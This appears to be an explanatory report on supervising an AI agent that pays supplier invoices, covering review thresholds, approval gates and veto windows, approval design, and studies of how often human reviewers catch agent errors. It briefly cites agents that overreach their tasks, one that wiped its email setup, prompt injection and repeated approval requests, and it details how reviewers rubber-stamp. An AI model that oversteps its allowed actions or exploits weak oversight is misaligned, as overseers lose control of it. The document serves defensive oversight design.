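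L can differ from the amount of the payment. An honest supplier who receives a duplicate payment will usually return it, so the loss is small. Changing a supplier's bank account number moves no money, but if an error goes unnoticed for three months and the supplier is due €18,400 a month, L is €55,200. Reviewing the change then avoids an expected loss of about €77, three times as much as reviewing one of the monthly payments. An unexpected change of bank is also more likely to be an error. If p is 0.02 instead of 0.002, the threshold falls to about €360.

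The manufacturer might use these rules. Requests beyond a cap go to the supervisor.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and purchase orders | Free | Changes nothing, and the agent can't send the contents elsewhere |
| Match an invoice to an order | Free | The company can correct a mismatch before payment |
| Pay up to €3,500 to an account at least 90 days old | Capped at €3,500 per payee in 30 days and €30,000 a day in total | Review would cost more than it saves, but the total needs a limit |
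| Pay more than €3,500 and up to €100,000 | Gated | Review avoids more loss than it costs |
| Make the first payment to a new or changed account | Gated, whatever the amount | Novel, and a fraudster may not return the money |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Gated, after a call to the supplier's old number | Redirects all later payments |
| Send a payment notice from a template | Capped at 100 a day, to registered addresses only | Leaves the company, but the wording is fixed |
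| Pay more than €100,000 | Forbidden | The finance director makes these rare payments by hand |
| Delete payment records or change the agent's own limits | Forbidden | Paying suppliers requires neither |

The formula doesn't work for harms that have no price. If a company entered a sum for disclosing a sole trader's medical letter, the result would depend almost entirely on the sum it chose. The formula also gives the wrong answer if the company counts only its own losses, because the person whose data the agent discloses may suffer most of the harm. X0PA, a recruitment software company in another IMDA case study, keeps human approval for shortlisting and final selection. A good applicant rejected by mistake can miss out on a job, even though the employer may lose little.

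The formula also handles rare, ruinous losses badly. Suppose an error has a one-in-a-million chance but would cost €5 million and close the company. Review avoids an expected loss of only €3.50 and costs €5, so under the formula, the company should skip the review. Few owners would agree, because a closed company can't make up the loss with savings elsewhere. A prohibition is a better safeguard here than a reviewer who may miss the error, which is why the table forbids the largest payments.

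### Hard cases

Forty payments of €500 come to €20,000. None of them justifies review on its own, but if one forged invoice template or one misreading caused them all, the company has in effect made a single large error. Huang and Zhou mention actions that are individually safe but collectively dangerous, and recommend several layers of containment, including rate limits and budget caps. A rule that examines one request at a time can't detect the total, so the agent program has to keep a count for each payee. Under the table's limit of €3,500 in 30 days, the eighth payment of €500 goes to the supervisor. The limit has two drawbacks: it will also catch an honest supplier who delivers every day, and a fraudster with ten accounts can avoid it until payments reach the daily limit.

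Reading can expose private data even though it changes nothing, because it puts the data into the model's input and the agent can later email them outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns of prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system processes, which may aim to extract private data. Claude Code runs a built-in list of read-only commands without asking, but Anthropic has had to make exceptions. In manual mode, for example, the program asks before running some forms of a command that lists active programs, because they also print environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. Reading is thus sensitive if the data are private and the agent has some way to send them out. The payment agent's free access to invoices is defensible only because its emails use fixed templates.

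Saving a draft can have the same effect as sending it if another system sends drafts automatically. Suppose the payment agent may only save emails to a folder, but the mail server sends everything in that folder at six o'clock. The company has given the agent permission to write a file, and a supplier receives an email as a result. Chen and colleagues note more generally that the action a model selects is not the same as the permission the system ultimately exercises. The company should trace each output to the next point where a person looks at it. If nobody looks at the email before it is sent, saving the draft needs the same rule as sending it.

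A change that is easy to undo may cause irreversible harm before anyone notices it. When an agent changes the account number for a monthly payment, a supervisor can restore the old one in a minute, but this doesn't help if the payment has already gone to the new account. An action therefore counts as reversible only if the company will notice the error and undo it before the first irreversible consequence.

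The Dayos scheme seems weak on this point. It fully automates password resets and access requests, which are among the 60 per cent of tickets in its lowest tier, on the grounds that they are fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the user who made the request confirms it, and a reviewer audits a selection of actions biweekly. But an impostor who asks for access will also confirm the solution, and can then copy files within minutes. Even if "biweekly" means twice a week, the company may withdraw the access days too late, or never if the audit doesn't include that ticket.

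### Autonomy that an agent earns

Bengio and colleagues propose that developers and companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers would use data on the agent's performance to decide when to do this. The argument is partly practical, since people can't approve every step of a long task and start approving requests without looking if they see too many.

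Some coding agents already let users approve future actions in advance. In Claude Code, a user who approves a command can choose not to be asked again, and the program saves a rule allowing that command in that project. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. CodeBuddy works similarly but can require fresh approval if a later command looks riskier than the one the user approved. These features spare users many approval prompts, but a single approval is little evidence that an agent is reliable. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, sorts its agents into five levels of agency and is adding software that enforces policies while agents run before it enables the higher levels.

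By the sampling estimate given earlier, 3,000 routine payments without an error would let the company set p in the formula at 0.001 instead of 0.002. This would double the threshold for review from about €3,570 to about €7,140, a worthwhile change for a company with many mid-sized invoices.

However, a good record on routine cases shows little about rare ones. In six months of working days, the agent might take 250,000 actions, only 24 of which change bank details. Even if all 24 are correct, the true error rate for such changes could be as high as 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, review is worth its cost when the possible loss is above about €60. And if none of the 24 notes was forged, the company has learned nothing about how the agent handles forgeries. These gaps do not show in the overall success rate, because bank changes make up only about one action in 10,000.

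The proposal can meet this objection if the company keeps a separate record for each type of action and uses the highest plausible error rate instead of the observed one. Bengio and colleagues tie human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, so they are not suggesting that an agent that is good at filing should be allowed to change bank details. But they acknowledge that governance has not kept up with how companies grant and adjust autonomy, and they call for research on which practices work in real use.

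Testing with forged notes can fill some of the gap, as long as the forgeries resemble real ones. But if fraudsters learn that payments below €7,000 go through without review, they will send invoices for €6,900, and the error rate from past payments will no longer apply. That error rate also doesn't apply to a new version of the model, so after an update the company should return to the original threshold until the new version has its own record of 3,000 payments.

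## The operator's veto before an action takes effect

Under the manufacturer's rules, payments above €3,500 and all changes of bank details go to the payments supervisor. People might say she has a veto in any of three cases: the action waits until she approves it (an approval gate), it goes ahead unless she objects in time (a veto window), or she can only override a payment after it has gone out.

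### Acting on approval and acting unless vetoed

The distinction between the gate and the window is much older than AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale of automation has ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists the levels. At level five, the computer executes an action once the operator approves. At level six, the operator has a limited time to decline before the computer goes ahead. At level seven, the computer acts and then informs the operator, who can only override it.

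Critics think a single scale leaves out too much. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls it "mind-limiting" because on one dimension, more automation has to mean less human control. It proposes treating automation and human control as separate dimensions and aims for high levels of both. Zhu and Cai similarly object to placing agents on one ladder of autonomy.

An earlier refinement, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. This describes the payment agent better, because the agent can be almost fully automatic when it reads and matches invoices but at level five when it executes a large payment.

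### What each power prevents

A veto window prevents an error only if the supervisor notices the request in time, recognises the error, and gets her block to the agent program before the payment goes out. Suppose the probabilities of these steps are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, each given that the previous steps succeeded. The window then prevents 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 40%, of the errors. The gate requires only that she recognise the error, so it prevents 70% of them.

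| Of 100 wrong payments | Approval gate | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor doesn't notice in time | 0, because the payment waits | 40 |
| Supervisor looks but misses the error | 30 | 18 |
| Block arrives too late | 0 | 2 |
| Prevented | 70 | 40 |

The figures are invented, but if the operator recognizes errors equally well in both cases, a window can never prevent more errors than a gate. A longer window narrows the gap. If it raises the chance of noticing to 0.9, the window prevents about 60 of the 100 errors. But correct payments also have to wait longer, and avoiding delay was the reason for choosing a window.

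A gate and a window also differ when the supervisor is unsure. If she finds a payment odd but can't reach the supplier that afternoon, a gate holds the payment until she can. With a window, she has to either block a payment that may be correct or let it go through.

The disadvantage of the gate is that it delays every action it covers. To compare the two in money, let p again be the chance of an error, L the loss and €5 the cost of a review, and let d be the average cost of the gate's delay. The gate avoids a loss of 0.7 × p × L and costs €5 + d. The window avoids about 0.4 × p × L and costs €3, since the supervisor reviews only the 60 per cent of requests that she notices. The gate is therefore better if:

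**0.3 × p × L > €2 + d**

For a routine payment of €5,000 with p = 0.002, the left side is €3, so the gate is better only if its delay costs less than €1 on average. If one such payment in 50 misses a €100 discount for paying early, d is €2 and the window is better. For a first payment of €18,400 to a changed account, with p = 0.02, the left side is about €110. Few delays cost that much, so the gate is usually better. The comparison assumes that she reviews equally well with the gate and the window, which may not hold if the gate sends her so many requests that she stops reading them.

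An override can be enough when a mistake is easy to undo. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) describes three versions of a system that recognises when someone takes medicine and records it. One version records the event only after the user confirms it, another records it at once and offers an undo, and the third handles routine recording without asking. Undo is reasonable for a log entry, provided the user corrects any mistake before anyone uses the entry to decide on the next dose.

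### The steps of a sound approval

A gate can also fail because of how the program handles the approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect anything. An attacker who has taken over the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes. For example, an approval to change supplier 4471's bank details must commit to the exact new details that will be saved.

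The agent program first freezes the action. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software that saves a snapshot of the tool, its parameters, the records they refer to and the risk assessment, and then suspends the action. After approval, the program resumes from that snapshot. Without a snapshot, the supervisor might approve an account number ending in 965 while the model reads another email and replaces the number with one ending in 310. The program would then write a number she hadn't approved to the register.

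Next, the supervisor needs a request that she can judge:

| Field | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Target | Bank account of supplier 4471 |
| Present state | Account ending in 208, which has received 31 payments since 2023 |
| Change | Account ending in 965, at a different bank |
| Reason | Email received today at 08:12; nobody has called the supplier |
| Reversibility | The company can restore the old number but may lose any payment sent to the new one |
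| If she does nothing | The next payment, €18,400 on Friday, will wait |

If the request left out the current state, she might think the agent was filling in an empty field. If it left out the reason, she wouldn't know that the change is based on one email. Without the line on reversibility, she might treat the change as a clerical correction. The last line follows a suggestion by Nannini and colleagues that oversight documents cover the consequences of not acting as well as of acting.

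The program should fill in these fields from the frozen action and the register, because the model's summary may be wrong or incomplete. Kodathala and colleagues put the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. They tested 15 language models as automated approvers, and requests built this way raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The study tested no human approvers, so the gain for a payments supervisor is unknown.

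The program must also check who is answering. Pan and Hou's software sends the request to approvers designated in the tool's access policy. Nannini and colleagues distinguish permission, which blocks disallowed actions, from authority, which sends a consequential action to the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent that wiped its email setup did ask for confirmation, but from the researcher who wanted the email gone. A gate that accepts "yes" from anyone in the finance department's chat has the same flaw, and the flaw is worse if the agent can also post there.

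Kodathala and colleagues had users approve actions on their phones with a passkey, a cryptographic login. In their experiments, the phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own machine. The phone would still matter if an attacker controlled that machine.

The supervisor's approval should apply only to this one change and expire. Payment law already works this way for people who pay online. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of the EU's rules for payment services, requires that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. The rule doesn't cover a change in the manufacturer's own register, so the agent program has to enforce a similar limit there.

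Tying the approval to the new account number isn't enough. Suppose the supervisor approves 965 on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague speaks to the supplier and corrects the number to 512. If the agent acts on Wednesday, it overwrites the correction, and her approval still covers the change. Chen and colleagues note that an agent's observations may be out of date by the time it acts. In the design in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval therefore also depends on the current state of the data and lapses if that state changes.

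*Agenra* (2026) proposes approvals that work once and are used up even if the tool fails. An action may have taken effect even when the tool returns an error. For example, if a bank accepts a payment but its reply gets lost, a second attempt on the same approval could pay the supplier twice. Pan and Hou guard against repetition by giving each write a key. If the same key arrives again within a set time, 24 hours by default, the program returns the first result instead of repeating the action.

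The operator should give a reason for a refusal. Without one, the model may treat the refusal as a technical fault and try again, or create a second record for the supplier with the new number. A reason such as "Call the supplier on the old number first" gives the model a better next step. But a reason can't prevent the model from asking again, so the program also has to limit repeated requests. Kodathala and colleagues recommend merging duplicates, capping the number of pending requests and locking out an agent after repeated refusals, so that it can't obtain approval by asking often enough.

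Finally, the program logs the decision. Nannini and colleagues want the log to cover the proposed action, the notification, the decision, its rationale and the outcome. If the real supplier complains three months later that nobody has paid, the company can establish whether the supervisor approved 965 or the program wrote a different number. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages for running agents and, by their reading, none produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. The log should also include a check of the result. Pan and Hou's software can reread a record after a change and compare it with what the agent intended.

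The six steps ensure only that the program carries out the change the supervisor approved. If she reads the request, believes the email and approves, the money can still go to a fraudster even when all six steps work.

### Approving a plan or each step

In step approval, the supervisor decides on each sensitive action as it comes up. In plan approval, the agent lists its intended actions and she approves them together. If Friday's payment run contains 60 payments that need approval, reviewing each for seven and a half minutes takes a working day. Reviewing the list might take half an hour, and she may notice a pattern that is hard to see in individual requests, such as ten new suppliers with the same bank branch.

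Payment law also has a version of plan approval. For a batch of remote payments, the payer's authentication must be specific to the total amount and the payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), this is technically difficult because a batch may contain thousands of account numbers. It is also difficult for the reviewer, since nobody can check thousands of lines as carefully as one.

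A plan also can't contain details that the agent hasn't discovered yet. For example, "Update bank details where necessary, then pay" leaves open the most dangerous choice, namely which account to pay. Plan approval makes sense for steps with a fixed payee, account and amount. A step that depends on a detail discovered later needs its own approval.

A standing approval also covers actions the agent hasn't proposed yet. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, a later action must match the approved one in every detail except those the user has allowed to vary within stated limits. The approval also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry date. The supervisor might let the agent pay supplier 4471 at the account ending in 208, up to €4,000 per invoice and at most six times before 31 December. That would expose the company to up to €24,000 in payments, and the program should show her that total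 before she agrees.

### A second approver

A company can require two people to approve the most dangerous actions. The AI Act has a two-person rule for certain biometric identification systems. If two supervisors each catch 70 per cent of errors independently, only 9 per cent of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both, so together they catch 91 per cent.

The second person raises the share of errors caught by 21 percentage points. At €5 per review and p = 0.002, the second review is worth its cost for losses above about €11,900. For a change of bank details, with p = 0.02, the threshold is about €1,190, which a single monthly payment can exceed.

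It is optimistic to assume that two supervisors make errors independently. Both see the same request, and the second may approve it because the first already has. They will be more independent if they check different evidence, for example by having one call the supplier while the other compares the email with earlier correspondence. Requiring both to approve also blocks more correct actions. If each independently blocks 5 per cent of correct actions, together they block almost 10 per cent.

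### Holding one action while the rest continues

A gate is much more practical if it doesn't delay unrelated actions. Nannini and colleagues argue that companies will otherwise be tempted to reduce oversight because it creates a bottleneck. They propose that the agent program trace which planned actions need the held action's result, suspend only those, and continue with the others. After the decision, the program would check the suspended actions again against current data before executing them.

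While the change for supplier 4471 is pending, the agent can pay other suppliers and keep matching invoices, but the €18,400 payment is also on hold. If the supervisor refuses the change, the program checks whether the payment is still due and which account number is in the register.

Pan and Hou describe a working system that uses part of this design in software for managing work orders. Of its 85 tools, 20 require approval. When a request is pending, the agent receives a reference number and an estimated waiting time, and can work on other tasks until the decision arrives. Over four weeks, the agent made 1,247 requests to change something, and in 23 cases the software raised the risk level unnecessarily. These figures come from one system that the company built itself, and they don't measure how often the approvers were right.

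Tracing data alone will miss some dependencies. Suppose a €90,000 payment is waiting for approval and the company has €100,000 in the bank. The agent can make €40,000 of other payments without using any result of the held payment, leaving too little money for the held payment when the supervisor approves it. The program therefore has to reserve shared resources, such as the bank balance, for actions on hold.

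### How products ask for confirmation

Microsoft's Payables Agent, part of its Business Central accounting software, is similar to the agent in the example. It reads suppliers' invoices and creates draft purchase invoices for a person to review and approve. It stops and asks for help if it can't identify a supplier or classify an invoice line. Microsoft says a person must approve creating a supplier record or assigning an unusual account. The account appears to be one in the company's ledger, so this approval is not a check on where the money goes.

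According to Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities*, users can approve work from a task list beside the main screen or directly on the document. They can also give the agent instructions or stop a task. Each task has a timeline showing what the agent and people did. The agent has its own user identity, so its actions aren't recorded under an employee's name. Customers choose how to set up the mailbox the agent monitors. Microsoft points out that if suppliers don't have direct access to it, employees see the invoices first and can spot possible fraud.

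Programming agents let users switch off much more. Claude Code has saved approvals and a prompt-free mode, and OpenClaw has an "allow always" option. Kodathala and colleagues, who read OpenClaw's released code without running it, found that an "allow always" approval applies to the specific command and the folder in which it runs. They also found that the approval screen makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text, which makes it harder to hide part of a command from the user.

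Part of the difference is reasonable, because a programmer can usually undo an edit and is often the only person it affects. But in a finance department, a supervisor who finds the prompts annoying shouldn't be able to switch them off, because the money belongs to the company.

### Absence, disagreement and emergencies

The main weakness of the veto window is that it stops nothing when the supervisor is away. Suppose she notices 75 per cent of requests on the days she works and is away one day in five. This gives the average of 0.6 used above, but a fraudster who receives her out-of-office reply can time a request for a day when she is away.

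The company can start the veto period only once someone has opened the request, or have the program require approval for every action when nobody is on duty. It also needs a deputy with the same authority, named on a list that the agent can't edit. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the request should lapse and the payment should not go out. This follows IMDA's advice to refuse by default, but it means some honest suppliers will be paid late.

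If two supervisors disagree, the result depends on a rule that many companies may never have written down. Suppose both review a wrong payment and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of recognising the error. If one approval is enough to release the payment, they stop it only when both object, which happens 49 per cent of the time, so the company is less safe than it would be with one supervisor. If one veto is enough to block the payment, they stop it 91 per cent of the time.

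When two supervisors review an irreversible action, either one's veto should block it, and the program should wait for both answers. If it pays as soon as the first approval arrives, the second supervisor can only override the decision after the fact. One stubborn supervisor could hold up an honest supplier's payment indefinitely, so disputes should go to a third person, such as the finance director, who receives both supervisors' reasons and a deadline for deciding. The agent shouldn't choose who decides, because it might learn to pick whoever usually says yes.

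In an emergency, waiting for approval may do harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time, nobody can approve the individual action, so the organisation has to either let the system act without approval or not automate the task.

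Suppose the bank warns that a batch of payments leaving in 90 seconds includes one to an account it has linked to fraud, and the supervisor would need five minutes to check. The company can authorise the agent in advance to hold any batch that triggers such a warning. The hold can be lifted after the check, so at worst some honest suppliers receive their money a day late. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action, because an error that can be reversed causes only a limited loss.

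The decision is harder when an electricity company will cut off the factory at noon over an unpaid €9,000 bill and neither the supervisor nor her deputy answers. Paying by mistake could lose the manufacturer €9,000, but not paying would stop production. The manufacturer could list a few critical suppliers in advance and let payments to their existing accounts, up to a cap, go through after a veto window instead of waiting for approval. A supplier's claim that a payment is urgent shouldn't be enough to get the supplier listed, since a fraudster would make the same claim.

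## How well human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the payments supervisor recognises 70 per cent of the errors she reviews. That figure was a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. The usual argument for a veto is that a person who sees each sensitive action before it takes effect will block the bad ones. This is true only if the reviewer has the time and information to judge each request, forms her own view instead of going along with the agent, and is free to refuse.

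### Time

Suppose a larger company runs forty agents, and each sends 15 requests an hour for approval. That makes 600 requests an hour, enough to keep five reviewers busy at 30 seconds per request. If one request in 500 is bad, each reviewer handles 120 an hour and gets a bad one about every four hours. In an eight-hour shift, she reviews 960 requests, of which about two are bad on average, and on roughly one shift in seven she gets no bad ones.

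Five reviewers are too few in practice, because requests arrive unevenly and people take breaks. Thirty seconds also allows only a glance at each request. If each review took seven and a half minutes, the time allowed earlier for comparing an invoice with its order, the forty agents would keep 75 reviewers busy. Few companies would hire that many, so most will either accept cursory reviews or send fewer requests for review.

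People are also bad at watching for rare events. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on programming agents, cites Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people became much worse at detecting rare signals within the first half hour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

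Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the displayed text of one routine permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The underlying action was unchanged, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At 120 requests an hour, a reviewer would reach the fiftieth in 25 minutes.

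The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five in six dangerous commands, so shorter shifts would not have brought their catch rate close to 70 per cent.

A payments supervisor might do better than this result suggests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, while she would have to explain a missing €18,400. Anthropic also published the result as part of its case for replacing most prompts with an automated check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a much higher rate from an experiment with agents that tried to do more than their task required. Participants who approved or rejected actions as they came up blocked 142 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or about 60 per cent.

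Usage data are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click without reading. That may be right, but the percentage alone doesn't show it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 per cent if one request in 500 were bad. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which could mean that they read plans more carefully, or just that they often prefer a different approach.

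Their settings are better evidence that people are tired of the prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. In Anthropic's earlier study, users also switched off approvals more often as they gained experience. People also seem to review less when the work is harder to follow. In data from customers' own agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool requests on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

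### Information

A reviewer with plenty of time can still lack the information she needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

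A better request helps, as the section on vetoes explains, but the reviewer may not use the information in it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the built-in checks didn't reveal. The participants had the full requirements, could read and run the code, and knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

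One of the tasks resembles the payment agent's work. The agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. To catch the error, the reviewer had to consider that the code might mishandle refunds.

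Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the reviews failed. Participants did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness explains very little. But in 23 cases they did something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those examinations produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

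The participants usually didn't realise they had missed a defect. In 34 of 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company choosing someone to review payments should therefore probably look for an experienced accounts clerk, even one who has never used an agent.

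Experienced people take shortcuts too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct. An accounts payable reviewer who approved every invoice that matched its order would be taking a similar shortcut, and would miss a payment to a forged account.

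Catch rates differed widely across the three experiments, which changes the threshold at which review pays for itself. The table uses the earlier figures of €5 per review and one error in 500.

| Source of the catch rate | Errors caught | Review pays for losses above |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used so far | 70% | €3,570 |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, approval case by case | 60% | €4,190 |
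| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 39% | €6,340 |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 13.6% | €18,400 |

The €5 review cost in the last row is probably much too high, because the testers likely spent far less than €5 worth of time on each prompt. A 30-second glance costs about €0.33. At a 13.6 per cent catch rate, that is worth paying when an error would lose more than about €1,200, even though 86 per cent of errors still get through. None of these rates applies directly to payments, and they can vary widely within one study. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another.

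### Independent judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, even when it is wrong. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect a rested person making the first decision of the day. The AI Act's rules on human oversight mention it by name.

The idea comes from research on aviation and industrial control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to supervise routine work while depriving them of the practice they need when the automation fails. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured the effect in 1999 with simulated flight tasks. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that people in their study with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events the aid failed to flag, while people without one missed 3 per cent. Both groups could read the same instruments, but those with the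 aid had stopped relying on them.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received fair advice and others received advice that discriminated against certain applicants. Both groups were about equally likely to follow the advice, so human oversight did not filter out the discrimination. This is worrying for agents that affect people's rights, since the reviewers were supposed to be the safeguard. But a single recommendation about an applicant rarely proves discrimination. Some mistakes are easier to confirm, such as a wrong account number, which a reviewer can check by calling the supplier.

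Trust can also build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with all code.

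The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and don't claim to have shown a cause. They think habit explains the rise better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. That is suggestive, but a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to comment on. A company can separate the two explanations by planting errors, because planted errors stay equally hard to find when the agent improves.

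### Freedom to refuse

A payments supervisor may have the formal right to block a payment but face complaints from colleagues whenever she uses it. Suppose a reviewer in the forty-agent company catches 70 per cent of bad requests and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good ones. In a shift of 960 requests, she would block about 48 good ones and one or two bad ones. Her colleagues would think she was wrong nearly every time she refused a request. They would complain about the 48 delays the same day, while a forged account number might not be discovered for months.

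People refuse more readily when refusing has no consequences for them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) looks at web pages designed to manipulate users, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they did the task themselves, but they reported noticing fewer of the tricks. They protected themselves mainly by being cautious, often ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. This is good evidence that human supervision can work even when the supervisor doesn't understand exactly what is wrong. But people in an experiment can end a task without delaying a supplier's payment or having to explain the delay to a manager.

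People may not use a stop control even when they are allowed to and there is no manager to object. Perez describes a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and some tried to pull him free, but none pressed the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. He died ten days later. The parallel is rough because these were strangers in an emergency rather than employees with an assigned task, but the case suggests that a company should tell a particular person to use the veto and have them practise.

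### What a nominal check does to everyone else

Weak review may also change what a company is willing to automate. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume people can catch the algorithms' errors, which the evidence doesn't support. The human check then gives false reassurance, and an agency can adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

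Similarly, a finance director might refuse to let an agent act alone if it gets one payment in 500 wrong, but agree if a supervisor has to approve every payment. If the supervisor catches 13.6 per cent of the errors, about one payment in 580 will still be wrong, and the director will have accepted nearly all of the risk he meant to refuse.

Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit both to public review. He doesn't conclude that they should drop human review and let the algorithm run unsupervised. A private company has no comparable public process, but the finance director can still ask for a measured catch rate before he approves the agent.

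Critics also object that a reviewer can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of preventing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish made a similar argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the reviewer's name is on every approval, the company and the software firm can blame her when something goes wrong, even if the company gave her 960 requests that day.

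A reviewer and the company she works for can both be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's safety practices, including its failure to supervise drivers adequately. For each payment request, the approval log should show how many requests the supervisor had already handled and how long this one was open on her screen. If a loss leads to a dispute, the company can then tell whether she was careless or had an impossible workload.

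### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most obvious remedy is to send reviewers fewer, better-chosen requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including letting reviewers approve a whole plan or grant permissions that last for a session. The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests that reviewers who see fewer requests will catch more, but even the early catch rate was only 17 per cent.

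Choosing which requests to review is also difficult. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared case-by-case approval with an automatic mode and with rules that users wrote themselves. In a first sample of 94 participants, the self-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 19 points less than the automatic mode. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 40 points for the first comparison. Still, the result is evidence against letting each user decide what needs review. A finance department that sets thresholds from its own loss data may do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

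A company can also plant errors among the real requests. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error mode" in its non-binding guide to human oversight, to test users' judgement and whether they trust the system too much. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

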